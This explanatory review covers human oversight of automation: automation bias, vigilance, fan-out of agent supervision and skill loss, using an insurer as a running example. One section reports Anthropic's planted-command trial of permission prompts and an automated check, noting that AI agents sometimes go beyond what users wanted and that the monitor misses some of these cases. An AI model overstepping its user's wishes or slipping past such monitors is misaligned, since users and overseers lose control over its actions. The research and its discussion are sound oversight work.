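| Automation complacency | After the software has performed steadily for a while, if they have other work to do |
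| Automation bias | When the software displays a wrong recommendation, compared with the same claim shown without one |
| Vigilance decrement | Late in a spell of reviewing, with recovery after a break |
| Low-prevalence effect | Whenever few of the claims they see are wrong, even at the start of a shift |

### Anthropic's planted-command trial

A programmer who approves an AI agent's commands one at a time works under all of these conditions: the agent is usually right, dangerous commands are rare, the prompts go on for hours, and the programmer is trying to get something else done. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial of how well people do this job.

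The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a study of coding with Claude Code, its programming agent, in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was false, so approving it did no damage. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. The company then gave the same commands to its automated check, a model that decides whether to block or allow an action.

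Testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the automated check blocked 937, or 89%. The company also reports how often only one of them objected, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding every tester's judgement to the automated check would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943. Testers were also least useful where the check failed, rejecting 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it let through. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they don't support the hope that people will catch errors a machine misses.

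Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Time on the task also can't explain most of the misses, since about five in six testers approved the command even when it came early.

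Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It sells the agent whose work the prompts interrupt, and it published the trial while announcing that the automated check would replace those prompts by default on several of its plans. Testers also had no code of their own at risk, and those who thought the test environment was disposable might have approved commands they would refuse at work. Knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful, so the artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction.

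The trial's results also leave out how many harmless commands the testers and the check rejected, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, partly fills this gap, reporting that a version of the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for the company's staff. That version let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, a worse result than in the trial. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Users usually know whether they consented, and consent isn't in question when a planted command is clearly dangerous. The company wrote that the check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

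In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% in the earlier account. As with the doctors' overrides, that rate alone is poor evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands may be fine. A more telling comparison is that users reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole pieces of work, but only 3% of single prompts. Some of that difference must arise because a plan can be wrong in more ways than a single command, and because people may reject a plan merely to ask for changes. Still, it shows that the same users readily object to some of what the agent proposes.

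Many users have turned off the prompts that ask them to approve an agent's actions. Anthropic reports that 62% have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found something similar in 290 reports about agents' handling of files. Human review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files, so reading it more carefully would not have helped the user. For example, a request to run a program called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the program contains.

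### A lapse, or a sensible use of attention

Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency, which means checking less often than one should. Someone with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even an ideal supervisor will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a rare failure happens. To prove complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often the person should have looked, given the time and effort looking takes and the harm a missed failure could do, and then show that they looked less often than that.

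*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tests whether people check reliable automation too little, using a model of a flight simulation with one automated task. The model scores each way of dividing attention, and the best-scoring way was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a way that scored worse, which supports the view that their low checking was a lapse.

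That verdict depends on the costs in the model. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes an older engineering tradition in which people look at something when the expected value of the information outweighs the cost of getting it. On that view, people should check a machine less often if it fails less often. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* adds that busy operators may stop tracking a system's performance and rely on their earlier opinion of it. This could explain why people using steady automation stopped checking after 20 minutes, since each further check would have told them little. Relying on an earlier opinion would also make them slow to notice if the system got worse.

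Skimming flagged claims can be careless or sensible, depending on how many of them are wrong. At the insurer, reviewers who catch 60% of errors save more than they cost only if more than 3.3% of the claims they review are wrong. About 7% of flagged claims are wrong, so a reviewer who approves them without checking costs the insurer money. But if better software cut that share to one in 126, or about 0.8%, reading the claims carefully would cost more than it saved. Skimming would then be reasonable, and the insurer would do better to flag fewer claims than to demand more concentration.

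The person doing the checking may not face the same consequences as the organisation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. A programmer with a deadline loses time reading each prompt, but any harm from skipping one may fall on colleagues or customers.

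Skitka's experiment is the hardest to explain as a sensible use of attention, because the correct gauges were on the same screen as the wrong instructions and students could have checked them at a glance. But the students also had to follow a moving target, and relying on the aid raised their total score. People seem to divide their attention in a way that works well for ordinary cases but leaves less for the unusual ones that a supervisor is there to catch.

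### What helps

Telling people to be careful does very little to reduce errors. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students the same flying task and the same unreliable aid, but varied the precautions. Some students worked alone and others in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions, others that they must, and for half of them the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction. None of this reduced errors. Teaching students about the two typical errors cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but had no effect on the events they missed when the aid was silent. But Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a later review that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

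Planting known errors among the cases makes errors less rare and lets an organisation measure what its reviewers catch, but the evidence that it helps them catch more is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of improving searches for rare targets, including pairing up the searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting catch trials, which are images with a known answer, did no better at finding cancers than having two people screen each image.

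The insurer could plant 85 false claims a day in its flagged pile, raising the share of wrong claims there from 7% to 20% and adding about seven hours of reading. If its reviewers then corrected 28 real errors instead of 24 but wrongly overturned 20 correct claims instead of ten, the net gain would fall from 14 to eight. Planting errors is worthwhile only if missing a real error does much more harm than wrongly overturning a correct decision, as in cancer screening.

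Rest is the remedy with the best evidence, at least for the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's observers recovered fully after half an hour off, and Klein and Feltmate describe a later experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Feedback on performance also helped. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents, but they did not test this. Rest can't do much about errors that people miss even when fresh. If breaks had kept all of Anthropic's testers as alert as they were early on, about 83% would still have approved the dangerous command.

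Complacency may call for a different kind of rotation, in which the person temporarily takes the task back from the machine. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* also includes the effect of doing this among its benchmark results. For example, an insurer could have its reviewers decide some claims from scratch each day.

**Judging first.** Reviewers can't defer to the machine if they decide before seeing its answer. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system more often if they see its answer before forming their own. In Skitka's experiment, students without the aid caught nearly every event that it failed to announce, while students with the aid did better on ordinary events. Combining two separate judgements might capture both advantages, but the experiment didn't test this. The Swedish mammography trial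 came closer, since radiologists looked at each scan before they could turn on the AI's marks, but they could already see its risk score. Judging first also uses up most of the time the machine saves. The insurer could do it for 538 flagged claims, but not for 10,000.

Showing reviewers fewer prompts may not cure approval fatigue. In one version of the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people wrote rules in advance about which actions an agent could take, could never take, or had to ask about. They saw fewer prompts about overreaching actions than people under the other arrangements did, but approved a larger share of those prompts. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, people had personally approved 133.

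Explanations should help most when a prompt is hard to understand. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts show whether an action can be undone, which would let people save their attention for those that can't. But information helps only people who look at it, and Skitka's students had accurate gauges in view when they followed the wrong instructions. An explanation can also persuade a reviewer to accept a bad decision. Anthropic designed its automated check to exclude the agent's own messages so that they couldn't influence the check. Restoring those messages, along with the output of the agent's tools, made the check worse at catching overreach. That was a test of software, but an insurance reviewer may be open to the same persuasion, and might do better with the photographs and the policy terms than with the software's argument for its decision.

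## When to step in, and how many systems one person can supervise

Many automated processes, unlike a claim file, keep changing while someone reviews them, so the supervisor has to judge when to step in as well as whether something is wrong. Dekker and Woods studied that judgement in the late 1990s, when aviation planners in the United States and Europe wanted to let aircraft choose their own course, altitude and speed. Pilots would do more of the work of keeping clear of one another, and air traffic controllers, who until then had directed each flight, would manage only the exceptions.

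### Six people and a silent aircraft

Since the planned system didn't exist yet, Dekker and Woods brought four working controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot into a laboratory and taught them its proposed rules, using mock pages from future handbooks. The controllers had nearly 14 years' experience on average. The group worked through invented incidents in front of a picture of a future radar screen. In one, two streams of traffic were crossing when an aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude, just after its pilot had announced a climb. A rush-hour wave of other aircraft was approaching.

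In Dekker and Woods's terms, the radio failure was an anomaly. It became an exception only if the pilots nearby would not cope with it, and the controllers could not easily tell whether they would. The controllers couldn't determine the silent aircraft's altitude, and they disagreed about whether its pilot would continue to the airline's home base or land at the nearest suitable airport. One controller proposed asking the airline whether its engine data showed a climb, but another participant objected that this would take a lot of coordination.

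Their proposals then became more modest. One controller said that taking control of every incoming aircraft would be "a mad scramble". Asking all pilots to announce their moves in advance would swamp a controller who was already busy. Taking over only the leading aircraft would mix controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same airspace, and might push aircraft together. A general warning would help little when nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another pointed out that the approaching pilots would have a better view of the silent aircraft on their own collision displays.

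Dekker and Woods concluded that the controllers were making three choices at once: when to intervene, how broadly (how many aircraft to control) and how deeply (how much authority to take from each pilot). A controller who steps in early doesn't yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, so the intervention has to be broad. It slows traffic, annoys pilots who see no reason for it and may overload the controller. A controller who waits can see more clearly which aircraft are in danger, but must then give each of them detailed instructions in a situation that is already going wrong. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind and argue that neither training nor experience can remove it.

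Controllers may even learn the wrong lesson from experience. After a close call, they tend to step in earlier. But stepping in early prevents the trouble that would have shown whether it was necessary, so they may gradually go back to stepping in later, until another close call. Supervisors in newly automated steelworks in the 1970s had a related difficulty. They couldn't tell how their actions would interfere with the machine's attempts to correct a fault, and often let the fault grow.

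Suppose the insurer's software spreads its 10,000 decisions over ten hours, and a supervisor notices an odd run of payments to one repair garage. Stopping all payments would delay 1,000 claims an hour, nearly all of them correctly decided. Waiting three hours for proof would let 3,000 more decisions through. The double bind is worst when a pause is very disruptive and mistakes cannot be undone. The insurer is still better placed than the controllers, because it can pay a delayed claim later and may recover a wrong payment.

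An alarm doesn't solve the problem, since somebody still has to choose its threshold. If the threshold is low, the alarm sounds before there is much to see, and if it is high, the supervisor takes over in the middle of a crisis. In both cases the work is fully automatic until the alarm and fully manual after it. Dekker and Woods would instead have the machine report continuously on how hard it is to keep the process on target, and why. The supervisor could then investigate the difficulty and perhaps make a small correction before the machine reached its limit.

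The insurer's software might report during the morning that it was becoming less certain about photographs of hail damage, instead of handing them all to a clerk at noon. But such reports can cover only difficulties the software can detect, so they would not reveal the confident errors that also get past a confidence threshold. They also take time to read, which matters when one person supervises several systems.

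In one incident, the controllers proposed telling all aircraft which area to avoid, which they thought would be enough and easier than directing each one. This resembles oversight by design because it sets a rule for everyone in the airspace, although the controllers would be writing the rule during the incident.

The study was very small, and its participants discussed still pictures with no hard time limit. It can show how experienced people reason about stepping in, but not how often they would do it too early or too late. It included no comparison with controllers working under the existing system, and the proposed remedy remained an idea. The argument that the three choices depend on one another is persuasive, and other incidents in the same series, including thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, confirmed it. But the claim that no amount of practice would help goes well beyond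 what a few laboratory sessions could establish.

### Out of the loop

The participants in the radio incident were giving the traffic their full attention, but a supervisor who has left a machine to work by itself may have to find out what is going on before choosing what to do. The loss of understanding that makes a supervisor slow or wrong when taking over from automation is called the *out-of-the-loop problem*.

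In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes recommendations or decisions from stored knowledge. When the program failed, people who had relied on it took longer to make decisions. The delay was associated with low *situation awareness*, a person's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People who had kept more control over the task lost less situation awareness.

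Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including complacency and poorer feedback from the system. Their results pointed mainly to a change from active to passive processing, in which people take in less when they watch a decision than when they make it. If that is right, a supervisor could look at the screen all day and still be out of the loop. An insurance clerk who has read a hundred of the software's decisions on whiplash claims may understand such claims less well than a clerk who has decided twenty.

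Which part of the work the machine takes over may also matter. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment in which 30 people worked with different divisions of labour between person and computer. When people no longer carried out the task themselves, they had more difficulty recovering from automation failures. Loss of manual skill can also slow a takeover, but it takes longer to develop than these experiments lasted.

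### Do taller trees fall harder?

Researchers call the general pattern the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. More automation is thought to improve performance while it works but worsen performance when it fails. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) summarise and defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. DOA is the degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over more stages of a task or does more within a stage.

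The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and compared that order with the order of their results on a given measure. A correlation of +1 means the measure always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
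| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine work is clearer than the harm after a breakdown. Only five of the nine experiments that tested a breakdown found that people did worse after more automation. The correlations also show how consistently the results pointed one way, not how large the differences were, so an effect that slowed people by two seconds could count for as much as one that slowed them by two minutes.

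Both effects seemed much stronger when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. At the insurer, that would be the step from software that flags signs of fraud to software that refuses the claim. In the six experiments that crossed from analysis to action, the correlation for routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation for performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, which is weak support for a design rule. The pattern does fit the account of active and passive processing, since a person who still has to choose has a reason to keep up with events.

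Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students doing laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, looked separately at the four experiments that used other people, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. More automation improved routine performance in one, worsened it in another and made no difference in two. Only one of the four tested what happened after a breakdown, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model might work for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but there was little evidence for it in complex work.

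*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room, while a computer system did varying amounts of the work. During the test a valve stuck open. Greater automation had no detectable effect on how well or how quickly the crews dealt with the fault. Their measured situation awareness rose with greater automation, whereas the lumberjack model predicts that it falls.

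Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most important is that the failed valve was part of the plant, while the computer system that helped the crew with its procedures kept working. One would expect a better assistant to be useful, or at least harmless, when something else breaks. In Dekker and Woods's terms, the crews faced an anomaly, whereas the lumberjack model describes what happens when the automation itself can't handle the situation.

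The measure of situation awareness is also questionable. Operators were asked how important various plant readings were, and someone can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues added that eight crews might be too few to reveal an effect, that the experiment had no measure of routine performance, and that Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the operators' own opinions. Those opinions did support the model. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), a presentation of four control-room studies, Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation.

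In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. They repeated the analysis with two more test scenarios, which made it much more likely to detect a real effect, and again found no difference in response time or task performance. That largely answers the objection about numbers, but more data of the same kind can't answer the one about the valve.

Their other studies don't settle the matter either. In an earlier experiment at the French power company EDF's simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on how people handled failures. But most of the participants were engineers instead of licensed operators, and they worked alone instead of in crews. In a 2009 study, automation started up a simulated reactor and brought it to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the records for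 moments when operators had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

Other work in realistic settings gives some reason for optimism. Balfe found in *Impact of Automation* that people doing a complex control task reported less workload as automation increased, even during disruptions, and that their performance varied least at the highest level of automation. In a 2021 presentation for NASA, Wickens restated the lumberjack effect but added that transparency, or displays that show what the automation is doing, can reduce the harm when the automation fails. Dekker and Woods proposed a similar remedy for controllers.

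The two camps have mostly tested different situations. In the laboratory experiments, the automation failed in front of people with little training. The nuclear experiment used experts, and their automation worked while the plant malfunctioned. Both therefore provide little evidence on what an insurer wants to know, which is how experienced staff respond when the software itself goes wrong. The insurer could find out by switching the software off for an hour without warning and timing how long its staff take to reach their normal speed and accuracy.

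### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study robots have a simple way to estimate how many machines one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's independence by its *neglect time*, roughly how long it can work usefully without attention. *Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, explain that it increases when robots can work alone for longer or when each interaction takes less time. In its simplest form the calculation is:

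systems per person = unattended time ÷ attention time + 1

Suppose the insurer uses AI agents to investigate complicated injury claims. Each agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs a person for four minutes. During those 20 minutes, the person can serve five other agents, so one person can supervise six in total.

Six is an upper limit because the formula assumes that each agent needs help just as the person finishes with the one before. Real requests arrive at irregular times. Three agents may need help at once, so that two have to wait, and at other times the person sits idle and can't use that time to handle later requests in advance.

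Queueing theory can estimate how much working time agents lose while waiting for help. The table below assumes that agents stop working when they need help and that their requests are independent. It also assumes that the unattended time and the attention time vary randomly, following exponential distributions with averages of 20 and 4 minutes.

| Agents per person | Share of the person's time spent helping | Requests that have to wait | Average wait, in minutes |
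|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 17% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 47% | 32% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 60% | 47% | 2.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 72% | 5.7 |
| 8 | 93% | 88% | 10.4 |

With six agents, nearly three-quarters of requests have to wait, and the average wait across all requests is 5.7 minutes. On average, only four of the six agents are working, instead of the five that the formula predicts. If the insurer wants an average wait below one minute, each person can supervise at most two agents. Waits would be shorter if every request took exactly four minutes, but requests to a supervisor are rarely so uniform.

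Whether waiting matters depends on what the agent does while it waits. A six-minute pause on an injury claim costs the insurer almost nothing, so the insurer might reasonably give each person eight or more agents. With 30 agents per person, each agent would spend about 80% of its time waiting. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported the same share for agents in Claude sessions, although people there must also have kept agents waiting for other reasons, such as lunch breaks.

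If the process carries on while it waits for an answer, delay can do damage, so the order in which the person answers matters. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues warn in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (2011) that failing to reach high-priority tasks in time can have catastrophic consequences. They propose computer support to direct the operator's attention to the right task. The insurer would need such support if one agent was asking about a spelling mistake while another was about to pay €80,000 to the wrong person.

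Attention time isn't fixed, either. A supervisor who has been helping five other agents has to work out what the sixth has been doing before helping it. If that adds two minutes to each request, the formula's limit falls from six agents to just over four, before allowing for any queueing. The running reports that Dekker and Woods recommend might shorten the catching up, but the supervisor would have to read six sets of them. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a new model of fan-out is more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time, so the simple formula is best kept for a first estimate.

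Requests wait less when supervisors share the work. If three people each look after four agents, a request waits 2.6 minutes on average. If the same three people share all 12 agents, and whoever is free takes the next request, the average wait falls to 0.8 minutes. But the person who answers may never have seen the case before, so sharing works best for requests that someone can understand quickly.

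### Remote help for driverless cars

Driverless taxis rely on this kind of shared supervision. When a car's software cannot reliably determine how to proceed, for example at a blocked road, it can send a request to a remote assistant, who answers a question or suggests a route, while the car still does the driving.

Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive of the taxi company Cruise, said in November 2023 that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. By the fan-out formula, one assistant could have handled 25 to 50 cars. Cruise had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, so on those figures an assistant would have been busy for 30% to 80% of a shift, with the rest left as the spare capacity needed for requests that arrive irregularly.

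Waymo, a larger rival, told the US senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Averaged over the whole fleet, the cars can't have been getting help more than 2.3% of the time. The ratio doesn't show that Waymo's cars needed less than half as much help as Cruise's, because some of a fleet is always parked or charging, and a large pool of assistants can run with proportionally less spare capacity than a small one.

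Both the formula and the queueing table assume that systems need help independently of one another. If all six of the insurer's agents ask at the same moment, the last waits 20 minutes, however rarely each asks on an ordinary day. Waymo had a similar problem in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm. The company said that the sudden rise in requests created a backlog and that some of the delays added to congestion. The insurer's agents would be just as likely to need help together, since they all run the same software and one faulty update could stop them all.

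## Loss of skill in people who supervise automation

If a faulty update stopped all the insurer's agents at once, its staff would have to investigate the injury claims themselves. After several years of supervising agents, they might no longer know how. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of this loss of skill, with examples from industrial plants and aircraft.

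### Bainbridge's argument

The argument begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer couldn't automate, which tends to be the hardest part. At the insurer, software would take over claims for cracked windscreens and leave people to handle disputed injuries and accidents that no rule writer had foreseen.

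Automation takes away most of the practice people need to handle hard cases. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than before, even though lack of practice has reduced the skill they have.

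An organisation automates a job because a machine does it better than the operators, and then asks those operators to check the machine's work. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. People whose judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision may also be unable to recognise a bad one.

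People can often check an answer they couldn't have produced, so that last step doesn't always hold. The insurer's reviewer may be worse than the software at estimating repair costs, but can still phone the garage and learn that the car was never there. Where no such check exists, supervision has become harder since 1983. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, specialists answer about 65% of a set of doctoral-level science questions correctly, and the leading AI model about 94%. More practice would not let those specialists check the model by working out every answer themselves.

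### Three different losses

A supervisor may lack what a takeover requires for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy:

| What is missing | Example at the insurer | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A skill the person once had | A former claims handler no longer notices an inflated repair bill | Practice |
| A skill the person never acquired | A recruit who has only reviewed the software's decisions never learned to notice one | Training and experience from the start |
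| Current knowledge of the situation | A skilled handler takes over at noon without knowing which claims the software has paid | Time to catch up, or a briefing |

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) reports that medical educators call the failure to acquire a skill *never-skilling*. This failure can stay hidden for years. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. The insurer's oversight might likewise work well until its first reviewers retire.

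Even a well-practised operator can lack knowledge of the current situation, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to take over in an emergency does not have time to do this.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to steer) off. The researchers turned off different systems at different stages of the flight. A copilot followed the pilot's orders but offered no advice.

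Most pilots could still handle the aircraft. Flying an arrival without either aid, they left the assigned course once in 48 opportunities, although they strayed from the assigned speed seven times and the assigned altitude five times. They had more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight computer, using radio beacons:

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
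| Tuning in a beacon | 1 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Identifying the point at which to break off the landing | 7 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Flying the published heading after breaking off | 6 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without error. The researchers also disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. All 16 pilots noticed something wrong with a faulty altimeter, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots slowed the aircraft until the stall warning went off.

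Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009 after its airspeed readings became faulty, the automation handed control to the crew, and the aircraft stalled over the Atlantic. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* quotes the accident report, which listed a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the contributing causes.

Casner and colleagues had not tested the same pilots earlier in their careers and had no comparison group, so the experiment can't show how much skill the pilots had lost. But the pattern matches older findings. In 1971 Mengelkoch and colleagues retested trained pilots after four months without flying and found that they had kept most of their hand-eye skill but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill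 development* also reports that, across research on skill decay, skill declines more on mentally demanding tasks than on physical ones.

Pilots' hand-flying skills can also deteriorate. For *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues had 57 pilots, nearly all chosen at random, fly an approach by hand. Seven of 27 long-haul captains exceeded the limits for a pilot's licence, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had more than four times as many flying hours but had averaged only 3.4 landings in the previous month, against 16.6 for the first officers. The captains were also 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, which could explain some of the difference.

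*Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots, including captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Recent practice predicted how accurately they flew better than total experience or time since flight school did. An insurer should therefore be wary of relying on a supervisor's 20 years of experience in claims if the supervisor has handled none in the last five.

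### Doctors who use AI to find polyps

The best-known study of AI and lost skill, by Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports how often 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, when working without AI. They found one in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards.

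The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). But the study did not randomise the examinations, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. Once endoscopists had AI for some patients, they may also have examined a different mix of patients without it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

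| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate changed significantly from the first phase to the last. This is weaker evidence than the number of examinations suggests. Within the margin of error, the experienced group's rate could have fallen to about 23%, which would be nearly as bad as the Polish result, or risen to about 31%. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and their group was still gaining experience, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The endoscopists also judged the size of polyps by eye.

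The two studies can both be right, because Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while the doctors were still using AI on other patients, and Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the AI was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors may have kept their ability but begun to look less thoroughly. That would reassure a hospital that gives up its AI more than an insurer that plans to keep using its software.

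### Programmers who learn with AI

Unlike these doctors, who already had the skill in question, the 52 programmers in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) were learning a new one. They knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a random half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

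The programmers who used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them how to do so.

Within the AI group, results varied with how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two people had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have asked better questions.

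The experiment lasted about an hour and the quiz followed immediately, so it measured early learning rather than the growth of expertise over years. Participants were also told to finish as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to study. Shen did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where Tamkin is a researcher, though the result does little to promote the company's products.

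Other experiments from 2026 found conflicting average effects of AI assistance on later unaided performance. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 667 people worked on fraction problems, and those who had used an assistant did worse after losing access to it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with the opposite result. They gave some of 211 people an assistant and found that it raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with most of the gain remaining a week later. The gains went mainly to people who had asked for explanations. Those who had the assistant generate text lost their advantage when they worked alone.

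Fan concludes that no study yet shows whether AI is eroding skills across a population. Experiments that measure learning are small, and the large datasets on AI use don't record what people can do without it.

### What engineers notice about themselves

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Several worried that their skills were fading. One explained that debugging a hard problem by hand means reading a lot of code that is irrelevant to the problem but teaches the engineer how the system works. An engineer who lets the AI go straight to the fault misses this learning.

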